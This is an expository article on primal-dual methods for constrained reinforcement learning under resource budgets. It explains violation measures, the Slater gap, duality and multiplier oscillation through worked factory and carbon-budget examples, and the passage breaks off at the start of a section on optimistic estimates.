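# Primal-dual reinforcement learning under resource budgets, and its bounds on constraint violation

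## What a budget means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many tasks, the actions also use up resources such as fuel, money, battery charge or a carbon dioxide allowance. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a budget for that use. For large applications, practitioners tend to prefer primal-dual methods, which penalize resource use, raising the penalty when the program exceeds its budget and lowering it when the program stays under. Researchers have proved bounds on how much these methods can exceed the budget while they learn. These bounds are easy to misread because authors use the same terms, especially "hard constraint", for guarantees of very different strength.

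### The constrained decision problem

Suppose a factory plans its production one week at a time. Each week is an *episode* of $H = 7$ daily steps. Every morning the controller observes the *state* of the factory (stock, waiting orders and the condition of the machines) and picks an *action*, such as which furnace to run. Each day yields a reward (the profit) and a cost (the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted). The factory then moves to a new state, partly by chance, because orders arrive and machines break unpredictably.

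A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state and each day a probability for every action. Its *value* is the total it yields over an episode on average, and with a budget in play there are two values to track, one for reward and one for cost:

$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big], \qquad V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The controller starts without information about how much each furnace earns or emits, or how today's choice changes tomorrow's state. It can learn this only by trying actions whose results are still uncertain, which is called *exploration*.

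A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is this set-up together with a budget $B$ and the problem

$$\max_{\pi} \; V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le B.$$

The framework comes from Altman (1999), and nearly all later work starts from it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write the constraint as above, with cost below a threshold. Others require a "utility" to stay above a threshold $b$. If the utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1 at every step, setting $c = 1 - u$ and $B = H - b$ turns one problem into the other.

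Because the constraint applies to expected emissions, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the budget in some weeks. Suppose the factory must commit to one furnace each Monday. The old furnace earns €10,000 a week and emits 140 tonnes, the new one earns €4,000 and emits 80, and the budget is 100 tonnes. Running the new furnace every week respects the budget but leaves 20 tonnes unused. The best policy chooses at random, using the old furnace with probability one third. Expected emissions are then exactly 100 tonnes and expected profit is €6,000. Efroni and colleagues stress that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random in this way, and that the usual method of working backwards from the last step to find the best single action can fail. The factory still emits 140 tonnes in an average of one week in three, but this doesn't violate the constraint.

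### Four budgets that all go by the name "hard"

Whether 140 tonnes in a bad week is acceptable depends on what the budget is for. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lists three guarantees that the literature calls "hard constraints", and papers on spending limits and physical safety add more. For resource budgets, it is enough to distinguish four requirements.

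One kind of budget limits the expected cost of the policy $\pi_t$ used in each episode $t$, so that $V_c^{\pi_t} \le B$. The coin-tossing factory meets this limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses "hard" in this sense and requires the limit to hold throughout learning with high probability.

A looser requirement allows some policies to exceed the limit in expectation but bounds the sum of their overspends, without subtracting what is left over in weeks under budget. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this sum hard violation in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. They add that neither this measure nor its weaker counterpart implies that each episode is safe.

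A hard-stop budget limits actual rather than expected consumption. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, treat the case in which total consumption over the whole learning process may not exceed a set level. In the related literature on bandits (decision problems with a single step per round), learning ends when the budget runs out. Efroni and colleagues note that their setting has no "real" budget in this sense, because overconsumption never shortens the learning process. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) also distinguishes budget constraints, which may not be violated even temporarily, from long-term constraints, which allow temporary violations.

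The strictest requirement is a limit that every single run must meet. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a probability,

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h) \le B\Big] = 1,$$

here without the discounting of later costs that their version allows. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an apt example, an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery until it reaches a charger. A policy that meets this limit only on average may strand the car on every second trip. There is also a per-step version. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, require the cost of every single transition to stay under a ceiling, with blackouts in power grids and crashes in autonomous driving as their motivation.

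A limit on expected cost only weakly constrains the cost of a single run. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that a policy with expected emissions of 100 tonnes a week emits 200 tonnes or more in at most half of all weeks, and no tighter guarantee is possible without further information.

A multiplier, the price $\lambda$ per unit of resource in a primal-dual method, directly addresses only the limit on expected cost. Expectations add up, so

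$$V_{r-\lambda c}^{\pi} = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda V_c^{\pi}.$$

Charging $\lambda$ for each tonne on the day it is emitted is therefore the same as charging $\lambda$ for expected emissions over the week, so any method for ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the priced problem. Wachi and colleagues give this similarity between cost and reward as one reason the expected-cost form is so popular. The probability in the every-run limit does not split into daily charges in this way. A price can discourage spending from a hard-stop budget, but stopping the process when the budget runs out takes a separate rule. Because the price depends on expected cost, a primal-dual method can be used to try to limit the sum of overspends, but the plain version does not control that sum, for a reason the formulas show.

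### Counting what goes wrong during learning

A learner tries a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ over $T$ episodes. Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy that respects the budget. Three sums then describe how the learning went:

$$\text{reward regret:}\quad R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_r^{\pi^\star} - V_r^{\pi_t}\big)$$

$$\text{weak violation:}\quad W(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_c^{\pi_t} - B\big)$$

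$$\text{strong violation:}\quad S(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_c^{\pi_t} - B\big]_+ , \qquad [x]_+ = \max\{0,x\}.$$

Regret can be negative in some episodes, because a policy that breaks the budget can earn more than $\pi^\star$. Some authors therefore also take the positive part of each term of the regret. Weak violation can be negative too, in which case several papers report its total as zero.

Now suppose the policies alternate, so that expected emissions are 10 tonnes over budget in odd weeks and 10 tonnes under in even weeks. Weak violation is then 10 tonnes after every odd week and 0 after every even week. Strong violation grows by 10 tonnes every odd week and never shrinks, so after an even number $T$ of weekly episodes it is $5T$ tonnes, or 260 tonnes after a year. Efroni and colleagues call this effect "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret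 Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can reach zero weak regret while being unsafe in every second episode. The pattern is realistic because the plain primal-dual method tends to oscillate around the optimum. The Lagrange multiplier overshoots, the policy cuts emissions too far, and the multiplier falls again.

A bound on strong violation implies the same bound on weak violation. The converse fails, as the alternating factory shows.

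Strong violation is not always the right measure. Stradi and colleagues object to cancellation with the example of driving, where avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. But a tonne of carbon dioxide saved in March almost perfectly offsets an excess tonne emitted in February, so if the factory's real obligation is an annual cap, weak violation is close to what the regulator cares about. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe the weak measure as the standard one for budget-style and long-run average limits. Strong violation is the better measure if the permit applies week by week, or if the resource is the capacity of a power line, because using less later does not make up for exceeding the limit earlier.

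Even strong violation is calculated from expected costs. The factory that tosses a coin each week, and so lights its old furnace one week in three on average, has a strong violation of zero, although it overshoots by 40 tonnes in a third of its weeks. Its policy stays the same and only the outcome varies, whereas the alternating factory changes its policy from week to week. Sums of the kind above don't include overspending that happens by chance under a fixed policy.

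The classical guarantees cover a mixture of the policies produced in training. Here, that means drawing one of the alternating policies at random, which puts expected emissions exactly on budget. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, object that in practice people deploy a single policy rather than such a mixture. If the factory stops learning after an odd week and keeps the policy it has, its expected emissions will be 10 tonnes over budget from then on.

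### What a square-root bound allows

Most results in this field bound regret and violation by $O(\sqrt{T})$. This means that, for some constant $C$, the total stays below $C\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ is large enough. A tilde, as in $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$, means that logarithmic factors are omitted too. The bound allows a total violation of $100C$ over 10,000 episodes and $1{,}000C$ over a million. The permitted total grows without limit, while the permitted average per episode, $C/\sqrt{T}$, falls from $C/100$ to $C/1{,}000$. The following compares this bound, with $C = 50$ tonnes, to the alternating factory.

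| Episodes | Bound $C\sqrt{T}$ on the total | Average per episode under the bound | Strong violation of the alternating factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 t | 5 t | 500 t |
| 10,000 | 5,000 t | 0.5 t | 50,000 t |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 t | 0.05 t | 5,000,000 t |

A bound on strong violation, unlike one on weak violation, also limits how often large overspends can occur. If the positive overspends sum to at most $C\sqrt{T}$, then at most $C\sqrt{T}/10$ episodes can have an expected overspend of more than 10 tonnes. With the same $C$, that is at most 500 of 10,000 episodes (5%), or 5,000 of a million (0.5%).

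The constant in a violation bound matters as much as the square-root growth. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) restates the bounds of Efroni and colleagues as $\tilde{O}(H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|^3|\mathcal{A}|T})$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of episodes, and each step uses at most 1 unit of the resource. For a toy factory with 10 states, 3 actions and 7 steps, the constant is about 2,700, ignoring logarithms and numerical factors. The factory can never exceed its budget by more than 7 units in an episode, so the bound is uninformative until $2{,}700\sqrt{T}$ drops below $7T$. That takes roughly 150,000 episodes, or close to three thousand years at one episode a week. An actual run will usually do far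 better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem describes how errors shrink in the long run, and is poor evidence that a particular budget will hold in a process with few episodes.

### The Slater gap

Most of the constants also depend on how much room the budget leaves. The *Slater gap* is the margin by which the most frugal available policy stays under budget:

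$$\xi = \max_\pi \big(B - V_c^\pi\big).$$

With several budgets it is the largest margin that a single policy can keep on all of them at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes it as a measure of the size of the feasible region, that is, of the set of policies within budget. If the factory's only options are the two furnaces, the gap is $100 - 80 = 20$ tonnes. (If it may also shut down for the week, the gap is the full 100.)

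The gap matters to primal-dual methods because it caps the price. Let $\bar\pi$ be the most frugal policy and $\lambda^\star$ the optimal price. At that price no policy can beat $V_r^{\pi^\star}$ once its unspent budget counts as income, so $V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^\star \xi \le V_r^{\pi^\star}$, and hence

$$\lambda^\star \le \frac{V_r^{\pi^\star} - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\xi}.$$

For the two furnaces this gives $(6{,}000 - 4{,}000)/20$, or €100 a tonne, which happens to be the optimal price because it makes the two furnaces equally attractive. When the environment is unknown, so is the numerator, and the largest possible reward is used instead. With rewards of at most 1 per step the ceiling becomes $H/\xi$, so a gap one tenth as wide makes it ten times as high. The algorithm must then search a wider range of prices, which worsens the bounds.

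Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ must have a regret bound that depends on the gap. An algorithm that allows violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ can avoid this dependence. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) achieves $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ regret and violation without assuming a gap when costs come from a fixed distribution, and also gives guarantees for the strong measure.

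### Why exploration puts the budget at risk

The most ambitious goal is to stay within the expected-cost limit in every episode, including the first. A learner that starts with no knowledge cannot guarantee this, because whatever it does in the first episode may exceed the limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) therefore calls knowledge of one safe action "absolutely necessary", and Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for limits that apply at every step.

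Knowing a policy that only just meets the limit is not enough either. Suppose the limit is 100 tonnes and the controller knows one furnace, which emits exactly that much. A second, untested furnace may emit 90 tonnes and earn much more, or it may emit 180. The controller can only find out by lighting it, but lighting it with any positive probability would break the limit if it emits 180. A controller that insists on safety therefore never lights it and never learns which case is true. If the furnace would have emitted 90 tonnes, the controller forgoes the same profit every week, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, prove the general result that an algorithm that meets the threshold in every round with high probability must in general suffer linear regret, unless it knows a strategy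 strictly below the threshold.

A margin removes the obstacle because the learner can use it for experiments. Suppose the known furnace emits 80 tonnes. The controller can light the untested one with probability $p$ as long as $80(1-p) + 180p \le 100$, which allows $p = 0.2$, or one week in five. As measurements come in, the worst plausible figure for the new furnace falls from 180 towards its true value, and once it drops below 100 the controller may run that furnace all the time. The safe algorithm in the 2024 paper by Stradi and colleagues works on this principle. How fast it can learn depends heavily on the margin. If the known furnace emits 98 tonnes, the same calculation gives only one experiment in 41 weeks.

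The limit still holds only in expectation over the draw, and the factory emits 180 tonnes in a week when the experiment goes badly. The trick is therefore useless if every run must stay within the limit. Shi and colleagues require safety at every step, so they also assume that the agent starts with a known set of safe states and transitions and knows in advance which states can follow each action.

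The achievable guarantee therefore depends on what the learner knows at the start. Liu and colleagues show that an algorithm given a strictly safe policy can keep violation at zero, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and still hold regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is, the algorithm can keep weak violation below a constant that does not grow with $T$. Knowing a strictly safe policy is often a mild assumption, since many systems have a do-nothing policy, and an idle factory emits very little. If the known policy has only a thin margin, regret increases less than earlier bounds suggested. Zuo and Stradi write $d$ for this margin and prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\xi + 1/(d\xi)$, up to logarithms and the size of the problem, together with a lower bound of the same form. Their algorithm first searches for a policy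 with a larger margin while staying within the expected-cost limit, and needs on the order of $1/(d\xi)$ episodes to find one with at least half the best possible margin. A small $d$ therefore adds a fixed amount of regret at the beginning and no longer multiplies the term that grows with $T$.

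## A factory with a carbon budget: how the multiplier steers the policy

A controller that already knows every profit and emission figure doesn't need to explore, but it still has to find the best policy within its budget. A primal-dual method does this by adjusting a price on emissions. A factory with two production modes and no uncertainty shows how this works. In each episode, the factory runs either dirty production, which earns 10 and emits 4, or clean production, which earns 6 and emits 1. The budget is 2.5 units of carbon per episode.

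If the factory runs dirty with probability $x$, it earns $6 + 4x$ and emits $1 + 3x$ in expectation. The budget allows $x$ up to $1/2$, so the best policy chooses dirty or clean production with equal probability and earns 8 on average. One more unit of carbon in the budget would let the factory raise $x$ by $1/3$ and earn $4/3$ more. The optimal carbon price is therefore $4/3$ per unit, which makes dirty and clean production equally profitable.

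### The two updates

The *Lagrangian* combines profit and budget in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi} - B\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrangian $L$ subtracts $\lambda$ from the profit for each unit of expected overspend and adds $\lambda$ for each unit left over. If a policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If it is within budget, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the profit. The budgeted problem therefore amounts to choosing the policy whose lowest $L$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is highest. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game between one player who picks the policy and another who picks the multiplier.

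A primal-dual method lets the players take turns:

$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda_t), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \big[\lambda_t + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_t} - B)\big]_+ .$$

The left formula is the *primal update* and the right one is the *dual update*. The step size $\eta$ sets how much the multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the budget, and the bracket keeps the multiplier from going below zero. Practical algorithms usually improve the policy slightly at each iteration instead of solving for the best one, and they estimate $V_c^{\pi_t}$ from observed costs.

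Here is the factory's run with $\eta = 0.2$ and a starting price of 0.

| Episode | Price | Production | Emissions minus budget | Total excess so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | dirty | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | dirty | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | dirty | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | dirty | +1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | dirty | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | clean | −1.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | dirty | +1.5 | 7.5 |
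| 8 | 1.5 | clean | −1.5 | 6.0 |

Five dirty episodes raise the price to 1.5, which is above 4/3, so the factory switches to clean production. The price then drops to 1.2, the factory switches back, and the two modes alternate from then on. Average emissions approach the budget of 2.5, reaching 2.56 after 100 episodes and 2.506 after 1,000, but each episode emits either 4 or 1. Strong violation, which adds up the excess from dirty episodes without subtracting the shortfall from clean ones, reaches 78 after 100 episodes and 753 after 1,000.

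The early excess of 7.5 equals the price of 1.5 divided by the step size of 0.2. This is no coincidence. Each dual update adds $\eta$ times the latest overspend to the price, so as long as the price never hits zero, the price is just $\eta$ times the accumulated excess. Where it does hit zero, the bracket can only push the price up, which leaves the inequality

$$W(T) \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

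Any upper bound on the multiplier therefore bounds the weak violation, and regret proofs for unknown environments use this step. The factory never makes up for its early excess, because the multiplier can only stay near 4/3 if the accumulated excess stays near 6.7. Starting the multiplier closer to 4/3 keeps the excess smaller. If it starts at 1.2, the factory runs dirty once and then alternates, and its total excess never goes above 1.5.

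A smaller step size makes the price steadier but slower to adjust. With $\eta = 0.02$, the price ends up moving between 1.32 and 1.35, but the factory needs 45 dirty episodes to get there and accumulates an excess of 67.5. The policy still switches fully between the two modes, because at any price other than 4/3 one mode is strictly better and the primal update always picks it.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows the same behaviour with step sizes that shrink over time, in a problem with one state and two actions where the best policy mixes the actions equally. When the multiplier's steps shrink faster than the policy's, the multiplier converges but the policy keeps jumping between its two extremes. Reversing the speeds makes the policy converge instead, yet according to the post, nearly all papers on CMDPs with two such speeds use the arrangement that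 fails. Changing the Lagrangian can also stop the oscillation.

Despite the oscillation, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove guarantees about long-run averages for tasks that go on indefinitely, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If the multiplier keeps adjusting and the controller always uses a best policy for its current value, the long-run average resource use stays within budget with probability one. The average reward comes within $\eta M^2/2$ of the optimum, where $M$ is the largest possible distance between the resource use in a step and the budget. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly within budget and that the measurements of resource use are unbiased.

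In the factory, $M = 1.5$ and the permitted loss is 0.225 per episode, though the run above loses nothing. A loss appears when large steps make the price hit its floor. Suppose the budget is 3 and $\eta = 1.5$. One dirty episode raises the price from 0 to 1.5, the next clean episode returns it to 0, and the cycle repeats. On average, the factory then earns 8 per episode and leaves half a unit of carbon unused, while the best policy would run dirty two thirds of the time and earn 8.67.

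Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to the whole sequence of actions, not to the policy in use when the updates stop. In the factory example, that final policy may be the dirty one.

### Counting visits turns the problem into a linear programme

With one decision per episode, profit and emissions are linear in $x$, but over several steps they stop being linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose the factory heats a furnace on Monday with probability $x$ and, if the furnace is hot, fires it on Tuesday with probability $y$. Tuesday's expected emissions then depend on the product $xy$. A policy that always heats and fires ($x = y = 1$) and one that never does ($x = y = 0$) have an average firing rate of a half, but the halfway policy $x = y = 1/2$ fires the furnace only a quarter of the time. Optimising over such products is a non-convex problem, and in general a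 search can get stuck in solutions that are only locally best.

The remedy is to describe a policy by what it visits. The *occupancy measure* $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the controller is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Expected cost is then a weighted sum, $V_c^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$, and so is expected reward. As Efroni and colleagues set out, the CMDP becomes

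$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le B,$$

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h \ge 2,$$

where $p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to state $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$, and the first-step visits must match the distribution of starting states. The last equation is bookkeeping: the controller can be in a state on Tuesday only as often as Monday's states and actions lead there. Everything in the problem is linear in $q$, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

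Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the sum over actions in the same state recovers the policy: $\pi_h(a \mid s) = q_h(s,a) / \sum_b q_h(s,b)$. In the furnace example, averaging the two occupancy measures gives a probability of one half that the furnace is hot and fires on Tuesday. Division then gives $x = 1/2$ and $y = 1$, so the factory tosses a coin on Monday and always fires a hot furnace. Its emissions are exactly the average of the two original policies' emissions.

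The linear programme also shows why an optimal policy may need to be random. Without a budget, the corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. A budget cuts off part of the set and can create a new corner on the edge between two deterministic policies. In the two-mode factory, that corner is the policy that chooses between the modes by tossing a fair coin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that with $K$ budgets, an optimal policy needs to mix at most $K+1$ deterministic ones.

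A deterministic policy can have a much lower return than a randomised one under the same budget. In one of Rawat's examples, an operator may keep or replace an engine in each period, and a budget limits how often it can be replaced. The best deterministic policy within budget never replaces the engine and has a return of 3.45. The policy found by linear programming replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41, uses the whole budget and has a return of 4.67.

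Operators may still have reasons to refuse a randomised policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and the difficulty of explaining a random decision. But the post also proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. If randomisation is allowed, the same check is a linear problem.

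A linear programme can solve the CMDP exactly without a multiplier, but it needs the transition probabilities, which a learner does not have, and one variable for every combination of step, state and action. Because the number of variables becomes prohibitive in large problems, Efroni and colleagues use a multiplier to turn the CMDP into a problem that ordinary methods can handle.

### Why the right price gives the right value

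A primal-dual method searches for the price at which the best achievable $L$ is lowest. This reverses the order of the original problem, which first fixes a policy and then looks for the worst price. Reversing the order can never give a smaller result, and in many non-convex problems it gives a strictly larger one. *Strong duality* means that the two results agree:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

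One can check this by hand in the two-mode factory. At price $\lambda$, the better mode gives $L = \max\{10 - 1.5\lambda,\; 6 + 1.5\lambda\}$, a V-shaped function of the price with a minimum of 8 at $\lambda = 4/3$. The dual update moves downhill on this V because the slope at any price is the budget minus the emissions of the best policy at that price.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) derives strong duality for general CMDPs from the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. Let $v(B)$ be the highest reward a policy can earn with budget $B$. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets $B_1$ and $B_2$, some policy has the averaged measure. That policy spends at most the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two rewards, so $v$ at the average budget is at least the average of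 $v(B_1)$ and $v(B_2)$. The same holds for unequal weights, so $v$ is concave, meaning each extra unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the previous one.

A concave curve lies below its tangent. Let $\lambda^\star$ be the slope of a tangent at $B$. For every policy,

$$V_r^{\pi} \le v(V_c^{\pi}) \le v(B) + \lambda^\star (V_c^{\pi} - B),$$

which rearranges to $L(\pi,\lambda^\star) \le v(B)$. At price $\lambda^\star$, then, no policy can push the Lagrangian above the best value of the budgeted problem, and the two orders agree. The proof needs a positive Slater gap, because at the tightest budget that any policy can meet, the tangent may be vertical and no finite price would do. If a neural network represents the policy, the equality holds up to an error that depends on how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy.

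The argument also shows why $\lambda^\star$ is called a *shadow price*. Where $v$ has a single tangent, $\lambda^\star$ is the extra reward per unit of added budget, for a small increase. In Rawat's engine example the multiplier is 6.09, and raising the replacement budget from 0.20 to 0.21 raises the return by 0.061.

With several budgets, each resource has its own multiplier. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) train a system that gathers facts from a database of linked entities so that a language model can answer a question. The system has separate multipliers for changes to its working set of facts, for interaction steps and for text length. It adds a fact only if the estimated benefit exceeds the penalty for the change. After training, users can set a cap on each resource or fix its multiplier.

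### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

No fixed price works reliably in the two-mode factory, even if it is set to the right value of 4/3 and subtracted from the reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Position* that a fixed penalty is a primal-dual method with a dual step size of zero. The factory always runs dirty and emits 4 if the price is below 4/3, and always runs clean and emits 1 if it is above. At exactly 4/3, every policy is optimal for the priced problem, including always running dirty, which exceeds the budget by 1.5 in every episode.

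Strong duality does not rule this out, since it concerns the value of the priced problem, not which solution an algorithm returns. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a standard solver may well return one, even when every deterministic policy is wrong for the budgeted problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three at random, every strategy breaks even, but only the random one is safe once the opponent can respond. The adjustable price acts like an opponent who responds, because dirty production becomes more expensive when the factory keeps running dirty.

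Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot with two constraints. It moves between a hub and two regions, and it may spend at most two thirds of its time outside each region. Within those limits, it should spend as much time as possible at the hub, where it earns 1 per step but cannot stay for two steps in a row. Charging for time outside a region has the same effect as paying a bonus for time inside it. If one bonus is higher, the robot can maximize its total reward without visiting the other region. If both are equal and below 1, it returns to the hub every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If both are equal and above 1, it enters one region and stays. If both are exactly 1, all routes earn the same, including those that ignore a region. No fixed pair of bonuses guarantees that the robot meets both limits, although a policy that chooses between its two available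 moves with equal probability meets them and spends as much time at the hub as they allow.

In larger problems, many deterministic policies lie between the dirtiest and the cleanest, and a fixed penalty might land close enough to the budget. But the right penalty is hard to find because it depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Setting it high would be safer, but Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) warn in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that large safety weights can produce policies that are safe because they do not achieve the goal. For example, if the two-mode factory could also shut down, any carbon price above 6 would close it.

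Ramirez and colleagues tested the search for a penalty on deep learning tasks outside reinforcement learning. To train a network with half its parameters removed, they needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable penalty by bisection, while a constrained method needs one. In a classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the penalties they tried came within a percentage point of the target, but an adjustable multiplier met the target over a wide range of step sizes.

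One of their arguments applies to CMDPs only in part. They show that in some non-convex problems no penalty recovers even the value of the constrained optimum, but in a CMDP randomisation closes that gap. Their points about the effort of searching for a penalty and about accountability do apply. Anyone can check a budget of 2.5 against measured emissions, whereas lowering a penalty from 1.4 to 1.3 may relax the same requirement but looks like routine tuning.

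A fixed price is the right model when the factory actually pays that price. A factory that pays a carbon tax and has no emissions cap should subtract the tax from its reward. Ramirez and colleagues likewise limit their argument to requirements that are not negotiable.

### A simulated factory that has to learn

Rawat tests the price mechanism on a factory with stock and changing demand. The state is the inventory, from 0 to 8 units, and whether demand is low or high. Each day the factory makes up to three units with either dirty or clean energy. A unit sells for 10. Making it with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while making it with clean energy costs 5 and emits half a tonne. Unsold stock costs 1 per unit per day. The task never ends, so Rawat discounts profits and emissions by 5% for each day of delay. The carbon budget is 31.35 discounted tonnes, 30% of what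 the most profitable unconstrained policy emits.

The problem is small enough to solve exactly as a linear programme with 144 variables. Rawat compares this solution with two versions of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run return of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. One version ignores the budget, while the other subtracts a carbon price from the reward and adjusts that price with the dual update. The figures for Q-learning are means and standard errors over ten runs with different random seeds.

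| Method | Return | Emissions (budget 31.35) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a budget | 257.8 ± 3.2 | 99.08 ± 2.62 | none |
| Lagrangian Q-learning | 178.4 ± 4.0 | 28.44 ± 3.60 | 1.40 |

In the production data, switching one unit from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and avoids 2.5 tonnes of emissions, so the optimal price is 3/2.5 = 1.20 per tonne. At this price, the two energy sources cost the same once emissions are included, and the linear programme's solution randomises between them in one state.

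The learned price rises from zero and settles at 1.40, about 17% too high, with almost no overshoot. At that price, a dirty unit costs 6.20 including carbon and a clean one 5.70, so a perfect optimiser would never use dirty energy. If it produced as much as the unconstrained optimum, it would emit only about 17 tonnes. The learned policies emit 28.44 tonnes on average, so they probably still use dirty energy in some states, which would mean that Q-learning has solved the priced problem only approximately.

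Lagrangian Q-learning earns 8.0 less than the optimum. Rawat's explanation is that the linear programme's policy randomises, while Q-learning finds a deterministic approximation. A deterministic policy cannot in general use up the budget exactly. The Q-learning policy leaves an average of 2.9 tonnes unused, worth about 3.5 at 1.20 per tonne. Another part of the gap arises because Rawat computes the optimum over an infinite future but stops the Q-learning evaluations after 100 days, which removes about 1 to 2% of the return, or roughly 2 to 4. The remaining gap is smaller than the standard error of 4.0.

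Emissions varied widely between runs. A standard error of 3.60 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 11.4 tonnes. If all ten runs had stayed within the budget of 31.35 tonnes while averaging 28.44, their standard deviation could not have exceeded 9.2. At least one of the ten learned policies must therefore have been over budget, even though the method as a whole counts as compliant in Rawat's results.

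## The first square-root bounds for an unknown environment

The simulated Q-learning factory adjusted its carbon price as it learned, but no theorem limited how much it could overspend in the process. Efroni and colleagues proved such limits for tasks with finitely many states and actions. They noted that Lagrangian methods were already at the core of many practical algorithms, but that nobody had analysed their regret. Their learner starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and in each episode it observes only the outcomes of the actions it takes. Their primal-dual algorithm, OptPrimalDual-CMDP, keeps reward regret and weak violation (which lets underspending cancel overspending) to order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes.

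### Optimistic estimates

The algorithm counts how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. From these $n$ visits it computes the average reward $\bar r$, the average cost $\bar c$ and the observed frequency $\bar p(s')$ of each next state. Averages over few visits are unreliable, so the algorithm shifts them by a *bonus* $b$:

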